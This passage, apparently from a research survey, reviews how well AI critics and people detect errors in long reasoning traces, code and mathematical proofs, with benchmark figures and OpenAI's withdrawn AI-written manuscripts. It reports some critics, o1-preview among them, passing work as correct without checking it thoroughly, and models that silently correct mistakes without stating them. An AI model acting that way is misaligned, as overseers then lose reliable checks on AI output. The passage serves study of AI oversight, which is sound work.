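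The number of human comments per thousand lines fell much more sharply. By June 2026 it was 36% of its early-2024 level for pull requests with signs of AI use and 46% for the rest. With nearly three times as much code and less than half as many comments per line, the total number of comments would be roughly the same as before. This is only a rough estimate because the two figures cover different sets of pull requests, but it would fit with reviewers spreading a fairly fixed amount of time over more code.

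The decline in comments was measured, but a decline in attention is only inferred from it, and Bodkin and colleagues didn't test whether reviewers missed more bugs. Comments per line could also fall because AI tools catch small problems before a person looks, or because models write long stretches of routine code that need little discussion. There are also signs that people inside AI companies read less code, though these are individual accounts. The paper quotes Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

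Bodkin and colleagues propose that AI companies check whether anyone still understands the work. In a comprehension audit, independent auditors choose a piece of research or engineering, study it, and then question the people responsible in a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes, much like a thesis defence. Those people must explain the design, the code and the results without help from an AI model, though they don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does. If nobody can explain an important part, the company has to pause any release that depends on it until someone can.

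The auditors would examine only a sample. If a quarter of projects would fail, 17 audits chosen at random would have a 99% chance of including at least one failure. If 5% would fail, a 99% chance would require 90 audits. These figures assume that failures are independent and that auditors recognise every one. Nobody has tried the audits at an AI company.

Understanding a program also doesn't guarantee finding its bugs. The developers in Fregnan and colleagues' experiment could presumably have explained what a discount function was for, but half of them missed the error in it. Random audits are much better at detecting a widespread problem than an isolated one. If people had failed to understand just one of 200 projects, 17 audits would have an 8.5% chance of including it.

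## Errors in long chains of reasoning: the effect of length and position

AI critics also seem to miss more flaws in long outputs, even though they don't get tired or run out of time. Much of the evidence comes from reasoning traces, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. A trace can run to thousands of words and include false starts, checks and changes of approach.

*Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeltaBench, a test set of long reasoning traces. The traces come from three reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B-Preview and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking) working on problems in maths, programming, science and general reasoning. The team used automatic checks to select traces that probably contained errors. The 1,236 selected traces average 4,418 tokens, and the longest has 13,246.

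Because the traces are so long, the team labelled sections rather than every step. GPT-4 grouped the steps into these sections, each covering one subtask, such as analysing the problem or checking a calculation. The average trace has 16 sections. Annotators with master's degrees or doctorates marked each section as correct or incorrect. For an incorrect section, they also recorded the first wrong step, explained the error and corrected it. Each trace had three annotators and two reviewers, and five more people made spot checks. The labels cost about $15 per trace, or roughly $18,500 in total.

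The annotators also marked which sections were useful. About 27% were redundant, and about two-thirds of the passages where a model reconsidered its work didn't help. A critic therefore has to read a lot of material that contributes nothing to the answer but may still contain errors.

### Critics on DeltaBench

Each critic read a whole trace and listed every section it thought contained an error.

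| Critic | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.2% | 37.4% | 40.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 49.9% | 35.4% | 37.8% |
| GPT-4o | 36.5% | 32.5% | 30.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2% | 32.7% | 28.4% |
| o1-preview | 27.9% | 30.6% | 27.0% |

The team calculated F1 for each trace and averaged the results, so GPT-4 Turbo's F1 is lower than the 45% that the formula gives for its average recall and precision. At 37% precision, a critic flags about five sound sections for every three flawed ones. GPT-4 Turbo still found at least one real error in 69% of traces, and the first error in 57%.

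The reasoning models did no better than the others. Examining the failures, He and colleagues found that o1-preview often assumed a trace was correct without checking it thoroughly. Some smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs ignored the request for a critique and tried to answer the original question. These failures reflect how the models followed instructions as much as their ability to recognise errors, so better training might remove many of them.

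Most critics were best at spotting calculation errors and worst at spotting strategy errors, such as a poor choice of method. DeepSeek-V3's F1 was 36% for calculation errors and 23% for strategy errors. A critic can recheck a calculation by reading one line, but recognizing that a method won't work requires understanding the whole problem.

### Process reward models

The team also tested process reward models, which give each step or section of a solution a numerical score for correctness but don't explain what is wrong. These models learn from step-level labels from people or automatic methods. Developers use the scores to train other models or to choose among candidate solutions.

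Turning scores into error reports requires a cut-off, which works like the criterion in signal detection theory. He et al. flagged any section that scored more than one standard deviation below the average. With this rule, the best process reward model, with 7 billion parameters, had an F1 of 29.2%, below GPT-4 Turbo's 40.8%. A version of the reward model ten times as large did slightly worse.

This ranking depends heavily on the cut-off. With an alternative rule based on the lowest 5% of scores, the same small model had 74% recall, 40% precision and an F1 of 46.5%, higher than any critic's. The team considers this an overestimate because the rule forces the model to flag a fixed share of sections. The figures are also hard to reconcile with the description of the rule. Flagging 5% of sections would produce less than one report per trace. If every trace contains an error, so few reports could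 reach 74% recall only if most of them were right, but the reported precision is 40%.

Ranking the sections by score avoids the need for a cut-off. The section that the best model scored lowest contained an error 49% of the time. For the five lowest-scored sections, the hit rate was 83%. A list of these sections could save a human reviewer a lot of reading, even though the scores alone are a poor way to judge whether a section contains an error.

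### Longer traces and harder problems

Critics' F1 scores fell as traces got longer. Critics such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o did well on traces of 1,000 to 3,000 tokens, but all the critics did much worse at 4,000 to 7,000. The process reward models' scores were lower overall but changed less with length. He and colleagues attribute this to the fact that critics process the whole trace at once, while process reward models score it one section at a time.

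But the long traces differed from the short ones in more than length. Models tend to write more when a problem is hard, and a critic that can't solve a problem will have trouble checking a solution of any length. A longer trace also has room for more errors and subtler ones. Length affects the scoring as well, because a random guess is less likely to hit a single flawed section in a longer trace.

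The process reward models judged the same traces and their scores were steadier, which is some evidence against these explanations. But their scores were already so low that they had less room to fall.

A similar problem affects the finding that models are poor critics of their own work. DeepSeek-R1's F1 was 36% lower on its own traces than on those of other reasoning models, but this may be because its own traces are harder to criticise. Calculation errors, the easiest kind to spot, made up only 3% of DeepSeek-R1's errors, compared with 18% of QwQ's. Separating the two explanations would require other critics' scores on DeepSeek-R1's traces. However, QwQ was also worse at criticising its own traces, even though its many calculation errors should have made them easier to criticise. Models therefore probably do have trouble finding their own mistakes, though the effect may be smaller than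 36%.

### Moving the same flaw through longer texts

A cleaner test of length keeps the flaw the same and changes only the text around it. Sovrano, Bauer and Bacchelli (2025) did this with computer code in *Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization*. They collected more than 750 files with known security flaws of three types, which let an attacker insert harmful input into a web page, a database query or a file path. They asked six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, to identify the vulnerable lines.

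In the original files, size and position could have been related to other features of the code. Sovrano and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which they moved the same vulnerable lines to different places in files of different sizes. The surrounding code came from the same file and software project, so the flaw didn't stand out as it would in random text. The models tended to miss flaws of all three types near the end of larger files, which the team calls being "lost in the end".

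Earlier studies instead found that models overlooked facts in the middle of a long text. Those studies mostly asked a model to retrieve a sentence, which requires much less reasoning than deciding whether code is safe. The result for code looks more like that of Fregnan and colleagues, whose human reviewers found one of the two planted bugs less often when it was in the last file than when it was in the first. This similarity doesn't imply a common cause. All six models are also now old.

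Longer inputs can hurt performance even when a model doesn't have to search for the relevant information. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports tests of five models on maths, coding and questions about texts. As the input grew, performance fell by 13.9% to 85%, even though the models could retrieve all the information they needed. Performance also fell when that information came immediately before the question. Having the model recite the relevant evidence before solving the problem reduced the loss.

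Long chains aren't always a problem, however. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested sixteen open-weight models on chains of simple inferences (A is true, if A then B, so B is true, and so on). Most had perfect or near-perfect accuracy on chains of up to 64 steps. At 128 steps, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 fell to 85%, but five models that answered without long reasoning still had perfect accuracy.

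None of these models had to look for a flaw, so the results may not carry over to critics. Still, the two studies together suggest that long texts are hard for models for reasons other than the number of steps. In the logic chains, every step depended only on the one before it, and there was nothing else to read. A critic of a long proof has to decide which of many earlier passages bear on the current step, and length may reduce accuracy mostly by making that decision harder.

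### Finding the first wrong step

*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of finding the first wrong step in a solution, using the easiest part of *ProcessBench*, which consists of 400 solutions to grade-school maths problems.

When DeepSeek-V3.2 checked each solution as a whole, it identified the first wrong step in 81% of the flawed solutions but also reported errors in 21% of the correct ones. With a method called GoV, which divides a solution into blocks and checks each against the problem and the preceding blocks, it found almost as many first errors (80%) and reported errors in only 5% of the correct solutions. For a smaller model, Qwen2.5-32B, GoV raised the share of first errors found from 46% to 68%, with slightly more false alarms. For Llama 3.3 70B, GoV made almost no difference. The whole-solution scores came from the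 benchmark's published leaderboard, so the comparisons may not be exact.

These solutions are short. When a critic checks blocks in order, the first visible contradiction may come well after the error, and this matters more in long solutions. Wang and colleagues give medical reasoning as an example. Suppose a model settles on the wrong disease in block 2. The next five blocks may all describe that disease accurately, and the first obvious problem may be a test result in block 8 that doesn't fit. A critic that checks each block against the previous ones will probably object to block 8, though the error is in block 2.

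The team's own method, PRO, tries to trace the problem to its source. It checks whether each block follows from what came before and supports the next block. If a block passes the first check but fails the second, a model splits the passage into smaller steps and checks again. The model then lists up to five blocks where the error might have started, rewrites each one, and tests whether the rewrite removes the inconsistency. A final comparison picks one block as the source.

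The extra work hardly helped on the grade-school problems, where PRO's combined score was within about one point of GoV's for each of the four models tested. It helped more on 450 medical traces with planted errors. There, PRO raised the share of first errors that Llama 3.3 70B located from 12% to 27%, while the share of correct traces the model accepted fell from 88% to 87%.

The team also used an arithmetic task where they could vary the reasoning depth and plant errors in half of the solutions. This controls difficulty better than DeltaBench does, because all the problems are of the same kind.

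| Depth of the problem | GoV's score | PRO's score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.4% | 98.4% |
| 4 | 90.6% | 94.1% |
| 6 | 72.3% | 79.8% |
| 8 | 46.6% | 56.5% |

Looking at later consequences helps more as the reasoning gets deeper, but it prevents only a small part of the decline. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) reports a related pattern in records of AI agents at work. On the longest quarter of runs, accuracy at finding the first error fell by 11 to 22 percentage points, while accuracy at labelling individual steps fell by only 4 to 13.

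### Critics from 2026

Newer models are much better at deciding whether a solution contains an error. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had three models write 237 step-by-step solutions to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard problems. Any errors were the models' own. Physicists and a pair of debating AI models separately looked for the first false step, and the lead author resolved their disagreements. By this standard, 107 solutions contained an error and 130 did not.

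Eight AI critics then read the solutions without knowing the correct answers. The results varied widely:

| Critic | Flawed solutions flagged | Sound solutions wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 72.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.9% | 17.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 42.6% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 97.2% | 92.2% |

DeepSeek V4 Flash has the highest recall but is useless as a critic because it flags almost every solution. Claude Fable 5's figures imply that about 77 of the 82 solutions it flagged contained an error. This precision is far higher than the 37% of the best critic on DeltaBench, but critics there had to identify the flawed sections, while here a critic is right if it flags a flawed solution for any reason. The physics solutions were also short, with a median of 12.5 steps among those with wrong answers.

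Critics had much more trouble finding the exact step. On average, the eight critics named the first false step in 26% of flawed solutions. They pointed to an earlier step in 15% and a later one in 21%, and they missed the error altogether in 38%. *CatchBench* (2026) reports that when critics had to name the decisive mistake in failed agent runs, even GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 were wrong about half the time.

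Locating the first error is difficult partly because the labels are ambiguous. In a pilot study by Yeadon and colleagues, pairs of human annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error but only 43% of the time on which step was the first wrong one. They disagreed most about exploratory passages, in which a model tries an approach and then drops it. For 19 solutions, the physicists, the AI debate and the final label all gave the same step. The critics named that step 38% of the time, so ambiguous labels probably don't explain most of their failures.

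The critics also relied heavily on knowing the correct final answer, which cut the share of errors they missed from 38% to 17%. They named the exact step more often, but the share of reports that named a step too late in the solution rose from 21% to 35%. Critics may have learned from the answer that something was wrong and then worked backwards from the end, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

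A false answer key was correspondingly harmful. In one condition, the team gave critics solutions with wrong answers and told them the answers were known to be correct. Claude Fable 5 then flagged only 19% of these solutions, compared with 83% when it had no answer key. In many cases, critics dropped an error they had previously located exactly. Answer keys do contain mistakes. Of 99 questions the team examined closely, 16 had a reference answer that was wrong or made no physical sense.

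### Locating an error and correcting it

A model that can't find an error may still be able to fix it. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them!* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) makes this distinction. Later work cites it for the finding that models corrected their mistakes only when told where they were. If this still holds, a critic that only points to the step containing the error could be very valuable.

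A model can also do the opposite and correct an error without pointing it out. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted simple mistakes such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the reasoning of four open-weight models and let them continue. In one example, an inserted mistake led the model to conclude in its reasoning that the answer was $20, but it then gave the correct answer, $18.

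On grade-school problems, three models based on DeepSeek-R1 silently corrected the mistake in 55% to 78% of cases and openly corrected it in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B openly recovered in 43% of cases on these problems and 82% on harder ones. To check whether the models were ignoring the flawed reasoning and solving the problem again, the team also hid the question from them. The silent corrections still occurred.

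Phan and colleagues then compared the models' internal activity as the models wrote their final answers. They calculated the average difference between runs in which a model silently recovered and ordinary runs in which its reasoning had been correct. Adding this difference to a model's activity made it better at identifying mistakes, and subtracting it made the model worse. So a model may have some internal signal of an error that doesn't appear in its written critique, which fits the gap Saunders and colleagues found between recognising flaws and stating them.

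Models rarely recovered from their own mistakes. The paper reports that they reached the right answer after wrong reasoning in at most 1.9% of cases, but this is a share of all problems, including the many where the reasoning was correct. When the reasoning was wrong, the models recovered up to 11% of the time, still far below the rates for inserted mistakes. Much of the difference may be due to difficulty, because the inserted mistakes were in problems the models could usually solve, while a model's own mistakes come from problems it finds hard. Either way, a model's success at fixing inserted mistakes is weak evidence of how it will handle errors that come from its own misunderstanding.

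### Reading the text in pieces

If length makes flaws harder to find, one remedy is to give the critic less text at a time. Sovrano and colleagues tried this with the security flaws, splitting the vulnerable files into chunks of different sizes and looking for the size that suited each model and type of flaw. This raised recall by more than 37% on average, but recall doesn't measure how many false alarms the extra checks added.

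Reading the physics solutions in pieces didn't help the critics. In one condition, Yeadon and colleagues revealed the steps one at a time and had critics judge each step before seeing the next. On average, the critics located the first error exactly in 20% of flawed solutions, compared with 26% when they read the whole solution, and they missed more errors. Because they could look back but not ahead, they didn't see later contradictions that might have revealed an earlier mistake, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of chunking.

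False alarms also accumulate over separate checks, as in the worked model. Claude Fable 5 wrongly flagged only about 3% of the sound solutions. But if those solutions had about ten steps each and the false alarms were independent, a sound 200-step solution would have a 49% chance of at least one false alarm.

Some chunks also can't be judged correctly on their own. *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) describes a program that uses its own version of a standard function for requesting memory. A model that sees only the code calling this function may assume that it behaves like the standard one, which returns an empty result when it fails. The code would be unsafe if that were true, so the model reports a flaw in a program that developers have already fixed. Missing context can also lead a model to correctly call a program vulnerable, but for the wrong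 reason.

Other flaws can't be seen when the text is split. Suppose one function receives a file name from a user, a second is supposed to remove dangerous characters, and a third opens the file. If the second function misses one kind of dangerous name, each function may still look reasonable by itself. A critic that sees only the third function can assume the name is safe and miss the flaw, or assume it is unsafe and raise a false alarm for every program that cleans the name properly.

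The critic could instead record which statements depend on which, as in the rewritten proofs of *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*. But a mistake by the critic can then spread. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), a checking system wrongly rejected an early statement about sums of consecutive integers because it had looked up a similar but different claim. It then flagged a run of 18 steps. A person could at least trace these false alarms to the one statement that caused them.

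The critic could also check the chunks in pairs, which would expose a contradiction between any two of them. A 200-step proof split into 20 chunks of ten steps has 190 pairs, so the critic would read each chunk 19 times. It could still miss a flaw that involves three pieces of code at once, like the one in the file-name example.

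## Grading competition proofs step by step

Competition mathematics is good for comparing ways of searching a long output for flaws, because experts can grade each proof against an official solution. Many of the problems also begin with "Prove that" and state the conclusion, so every submission ends with the right statement and graders can't use the last line to judge whether the proof is correct.

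Suppose the problem is to prove that *n*³ − *n* is divisible by 6 for every positive integer *n*, and a model writes:

1. *n*³ − *n* equals (*n* − 1)*n*(*n* + 1), a product of three consecutive integers.
2. One of any three consecutive integers is divisible by 3, and at least one is even, so the product is divisible by both 2 and 3.
3. A number divisible by both *a* and *b* is always divisible by *ab*.
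4. The product is therefore divisible by 6.

The conclusion is true, so trying values of *n* will never expose a problem. But step 3 is false. For example, 12 is divisible by both 4 and 6 but not by 24. The rule holds only if *a* and *b* have no common factor greater than 1, which is true of 2 and 3. One extra clause would repair the proof, and reasonable graders could disagree about whether to reject it.

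### Scores for steps and for whole proofs

The annotators of *Hard2Verify* would mark steps 3 and 4 as incorrect, since step 4 depends on step 3. Pandit and colleagues took 80 problems from ten recent sources, including the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam, a North American university competition. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 200 solutions to them. The annotators judged 1,080 of the 1,860 steps correct and 780 incorrect. A proof counts as sound only if every step is correct, and going by the published rates, only 42 of the 200 were sound. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were sound.

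The team then tested 29 models as critics. In the basic test, the critic read the whole proof once, without an official solution, and labeled every step. The team used a separate prompt to ask only for the first incorrect step.

| Critic | Incorrect steps caught | Correct steps accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Sound proofs accepted | First error located |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.7% | 94.4% | 93.7% | 85.7% | 62.7% |
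| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.6% | 88.1% | 90.5% | 81.0% | 52.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.7% | 94.5% | 79.7% | 88.1% | 49.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.7% | 97.5% | 58.9% | 97.6% | 25.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.1% | 98.2% | 20.3% | 97.6% | 12.0% |

Critics do better at rejecting flawed proofs than at catching incorrect steps because a flawed proof has about five incorrect steps on average, and catching any one of them is enough to reject it. Locating the first error is much harder. GPT-5 rejected 148 of the 158 flawed proofs but correctly identified the first incorrect step in only 99.

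Critics that read a proof once and grade it as a whole err mainly by accepting flawed proofs, and weaker critics do this more often. GPT-4.1 accepted nearly every step, correct or not. Even GPT-5's approval is less reliable than its scores suggest, because 10 of the 46 proofs it accepted (22%) were flawed. All these critics date from 2025, and newer models may do better.

In some of the missed errors, as in step 3 above, the solution treats a special case as the general one. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that an equation held for a single input and then assumed it held for all inputs. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 split a proof into cases and left one out. Seed-OSS-36B, an open-weight model from ByteDance, accepted both steps.

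Asking a model to label every step can help it find the first error in a proof. Pandit and colleagues compared asking directly for the first incorrect step with having the model label every step and taking the first one it labelled incorrect. Labelling every step raised Balanced F1 from 52 to 63 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 70 to 76 for GPT-5, but lowered it from 45 to 34 for Seed-OSS-36B. The team suggests that labelling makes a model examine each step more closely, which helps only if the model is capable enough to judge the steps.

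### Stricter instructions

An obvious way to correct a lenient critic is to tell it to be strict. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, using three sets of olympiad-level proofs that human experts had graded. They compared two frontier models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with four smaller open-weight models. Each model judged proofs under three prompts: one with minimal instructions, one with a grading rubric, and one, taken from Mahdavi and colleagues' work, that demanded a strict check of every step.

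The strict prompt made most models reject almost all the flawed proofs, but also many sound ones. It lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on sound and flawed proofs, by 27.3%. Naik and colleagues suggest that a model that checks one step at a time may overlook the proof's wider structure, which can resolve an apparent problem with an individual step.

Strictness can also mean demanding evidence. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* uses a quote-then-check prompt on 16 research-level proofs. The critic must look up each theorem the proof cites, quote its exact statement, and check that every condition holds. It must also copy out any passage it objects to, but the prompt tells it to ignore routine gaps that a careful reader could fill.

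A critic using this method on the proof about *n*³ − *n* would find the real divisibility rule and see that step 3 omits its condition about common factors. The critic might then decide that the omission is routine to repair and not report it.

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* reports that GPT-5.5, given this prompt, found 54% of the errors that human referees had identified, with 76% precision. It therefore missed flaws more often than it invented them, while the strict prompt in Naik and colleagues' tests produced the opposite pattern. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the proofs and models were different, but another important difference is that only one of the prompts told the critic which gaps to forgive.

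### How small models miss errors

In Naik and colleagues' study, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best judge, with a balanced accuracy of 87.7% averaged over all the prompts, and Qwen3.5-35B was the worst, with 76.6%. The small models accepted flawed proofs an average of 13.3 percentage points more often than the frontier models, but the two groups' rates of rejecting sound proofs differed by only 1.1 points.

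The team found two common patterns in how GPT-OSS-120B accepted flawed proofs. Sometimes the model repeated the flawed reasoning and agreed with it. At other times it invented the missing argument and gave the proof credit for it. A reader who knows that 2 and 3 have no common factor could easily fill the gap in step 3 above in the same way.

To test whether the small models could recognise these errors, the team had Claude Code, an AI coding agent, write and refine prompts for GPT-OSS-120B. One prompt uses the model's habit of fixing proofs by telling it to repair the proof, then reject it if the repair was more than trivial. For 137 of 140 flawed proofs, at least one of the 12 resulting prompts led the model to the right error. With the strictest prompt alone, the model found the right error in 108.

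Naik and colleagues conclude that small models already have much of the ability they need. Pandit and colleagues had suggested otherwise, noticing that the best critics also tended to be the best at solving hard problems. But Naik and colleagues' evidence has weaknesses. The coding agent refined the prompts on the same 140 proofs, and GPT-5 Mini wrote the descriptions of the "right" errors, of which humans checked only 15. Some prompts also rejected up to 37.3% of sound proofs. A user who has 12 sets of objections to a proof and doesn't know where the error is would have to work out which objection to believe.

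### Votes and single objections

A judge can read a proof several times, then either follow the majority verdict or reject the proof if any verdict is negative. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) found the second rule effective for mathematics, and the block-checking method described below uses it. As in the worked model, this rule raises the rejection rate for both flawed and sound proofs.

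For example, Claude Sonnet 4 rejected 58.9% of the flawed proofs in *Hard2Verify* and 2.4% of the sound ones. If repeated readings at these rates were independent, a flawed proof would get past three of them 0.411³, or 7%, of the time, and the full results would be:

| Rule | Flawed proofs rejected | Sound proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One reading | 59% | 2.4% |
| Majority of three readings | 63% | 0.2% |
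| Any objection in three readings | 93% | 7% |
| Any objection in eight readings | 99.9% | 18% |

One reading passes 65 of the 158 flawed proofs and rejects one of the 42 sound ones. Under the any-objection rule, three readings would pass 11 flawed proofs and reject three sound ones, while eight would pass almost no flawed proofs and reject about seven sound ones. That may be a good trade when most proofs are flawed. With 158 sound proofs and 42 flawed ones instead, eight readings would reject about 28 sound proofs.

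Taking a majority vote over several readings makes false alarms rarer, but it catches a flaw more often only if a single reading catches it more than half the time. If each reading catches a subtle error 40% of the time, a majority of three catches it only 35% of the time. The majority verdict therefore tends to err in the same direction as a single reading, which for most critics means passing flawed proofs.

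However, repeated readings are rarely independent, so the real gains are smaller. When GPT-5.5 repeatedly read the 16 research-level proofs with the quote-then-check prompt, the any-objection rule barely increased the number of errors found.

Pandit and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B on *Hard2Verify* and found that, at its lowest reasoning setting, taking a majority vote over as many as 16 readings made almost no difference. A single reading at the highest setting raised the model's Balanced F1 over steps from 60 to 71. They suggest that a critic needs time to work through the steps in order, which several quick readings don't provide.

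Using different prompts makes the readings less alike. Naik and colleagues had Claude Code search again, this time for a set of prompts that would also accept sound proofs. The resulting judge reads each proof 12 times, five with one general prompt and seven with specialised ones, such as a prompt for checking how the proof uses theorems. It accepts a proof if it passes at least eight readings, so five objections are enough to reject it. This is stricter than a majority vote but much more lenient than rejecting a proof on any single objection.

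On one of the three sets of proofs, the combination raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%. The share of proofs on which the model gave the same verdict three times in a row rose from 76.8% to 92.0%. Across the small models, the combination reduced both kinds of error, which a change in strictness alone couldn't do. Encouragingly, the prompts also helped other models, though they had been tuned only for GPT-OSS-120B.

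### Proofs rewritten as separate blocks

Another approach is to change the proof before checking it. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* divides a proof into pieces with a fixed number of lines, but such a cut can fall in the middle of an argument. The method in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* has a model divide the proof by its logic instead, in four stages:

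1. A model rewrites the proof as a theorem supported by propositions and lemmas (smaller results used along the way). Another call compares each block with the original, and the model can revise the rewrite twice.
2. A critic checks each block separately and classes each problem as a genuine gap, an acceptable omission or an error with an easy local repair.
3. A final call, the calibrator, compares the objections with the original proof, discards false alarms, adds errors the critic missed, and labels the original steps.
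4. The whole process runs up to eight times, and a step counts as incorrect if any run says so.

In one success, the critic caught an error in a solution to the sixth problem of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. An early result showed that a set *S* could not contain both a number *d* and its negative, −*d*. A later lemma used this as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in *S* had the same sign, but the set {3, −5} satisfies the first condition and not the second. The rewritten proof given to the critic put the early result right beside the argument that misused it.

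The team tested the method on *Hard2Verify* with GPT-5.4 mini and compared it with ordinary whole-proof readings by the same model. With eight runs each and the any-objection rule, both methods found about 90% of the incorrect steps. The block method wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps per proof and was more precise at a given level of recall. It also caught considerably more of the flawed proofs, but its precision in classifying proofs as flawed wasn't consistently better.

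On the 16 research-level proofs, a single run of a version adapted for GPT-5.5 found 66% of the errors with 77% precision. The ordinary reading, with the same requirements to quote and check, found 54% with 76% precision. The proofs had only 24 known errors, so the difference in recall is about three errors.

The block method also uses more model calls. The rewritten *Hard2Verify* proofs have about ten blocks each, so one run takes about 22 calls even if the first rewrite needs no changes. Eight runs take about 176 calls, compared with eight calls for eight ordinary readings. To see whether the extra calls explained the improvement, the team tried checking each original step in its own call, with the whole solution in view. The critic raised fewer false alarms but missed more errors, and it took about 56 calls per proof to match the recall of a single ordinary reading. Checking steps without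 the rest of the solution was worse for both false alarms and missed errors.

Each stage can also introduce errors. If the rewriting model repairs a flaw without reporting it, the critic will pass a flawed proof. If it drops a condition or misstates a claim, the critic will object to a mistake that isn't in the original. The second problem seems serious, because the method did worse than an ordinary reading when the team removed the calibrator and treated every objection from the block checks as genuine. Without the block checks, a single reading of the rewritten proof still did better than an ordinary reading of the original, so some of the benefit comes from the clearer text.

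### Marks out of seven

Olympiad graders give each proof a mark from 0 to 7, so they must judge how much damage a flaw does, not just whether to accept the proof. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, evaluated 20 models on this task. Their main test uses 48 solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The team started from correct solutions and planted errors that would reduce the mark by a chosen amount. The marking schemes came from MathArena, a project that tests AI models on recent competition problems.

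They measured agreement with the expert marks by quadratic weighted kappa:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,E_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{(i-j)^2}{49}$$

Here *O*ᵢⱼ is how often the expert gives *i* marks and the model gives *j*, and *E*ᵢⱼ is how often that pair would occur by chance. The score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Because the weights grow with the square of the difference, a disagreement of four marks counts 16 times as much as a disagreement of one.

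Two human experts scored 0.76 against each other. They gave exactly the same mark 58% of the time and came within one mark 85% of the time. None of the 14 models compared reached 0.70, even with a correct solution and the marking scheme. Without the solution and scheme, the best model scored 0.53. A grader who lacks them has to work out what a correct proof would contain, as critics usually must when they check new work.

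The results for four models with the full information show which way they err. Each vote takes the most common mark from 16 readings.

| Model | Kappa, one reading | Kappa, vote of 16 | Average marking error, one reading | Average marking error, vote of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.59 | 0.64 | −0.69 | −0.62 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.45 | 0.45 | +1.35 | +1.38 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.33 | 0.30 | +1.73 | +1.81 |
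| Kimi K2.5 | 0.20 | 0.28 | +2.24 | +2.15 |

Three of the four models give too many marks, and Kimi K2.5 gives over two marks too many per solution. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gives too few. Voting hardly changes this, because a model that marks too high in one reading usually does so in the next. The team also used a setting that makes a model's answers vary little between readings, so voting had less to correct.

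Ospanov and colleagues got better results by turning grading into a choice between marks. In their method, MABGrader, the model first writes a defence of each possible mark from 0 to 7. It then repeatedly rates how fair these defences are, focusing on the marks that look promising or that it has seldom rated. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's kappa rose to 0.63 and Qwen3.5-27B's to 0.57. Gemini's average error fell to +0.34, but Qwen's moved to −0.98, so Qwen went from marking too generously to marking too harshly. The method needs a correct solution and a marking scheme, which a new theorem doesn't have.

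The test is small, and all its errors were planted. Agreement on marks also doesn't prove that a model found the flaw. If an expert deducts two marks for a planted error, a model that misses the error but deducts two marks for a false alarm elsewhere in the proof will still agree with the expert.

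## Research proofs written by AI in 2026

Graders of competition proofs can usually compare them with an official solution. No such solution exists for a new theorem, so a critic has to search the proof without knowing whether it contains a flaw. In 2026, AI models began to write such proofs faster than mathematicians could read them. The flaws in these proofs are natural rather than planted, and nobody has a complete list of them.

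### 722 manuscripts at once

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, sorted into 372 families of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough. Liu's *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) adds that OpenAI credited the manuscripts to itself and named no human authors.

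The company withdrew three of them the next day. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), a sign error invalidated a central argument in one manuscript and a construction in two others that depended on it. OpenAI also revised fourteen more. The changes included repaired proofs, corrected claims, clearer hypotheses and dependencies, and an updated citation, according to a list Infobae quotes from Retraction Watch, a site that tracks withdrawn research.

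Accounts differ on who found the errors. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that it found them in an internal audit. Infobae's later article, *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), cites a Scientific American report that experts had detected the error behind the withdrawals. Both could be true if someone outside the company noticed the wrong sign and an audit then traced its effects. Neither article describes the search for errors.

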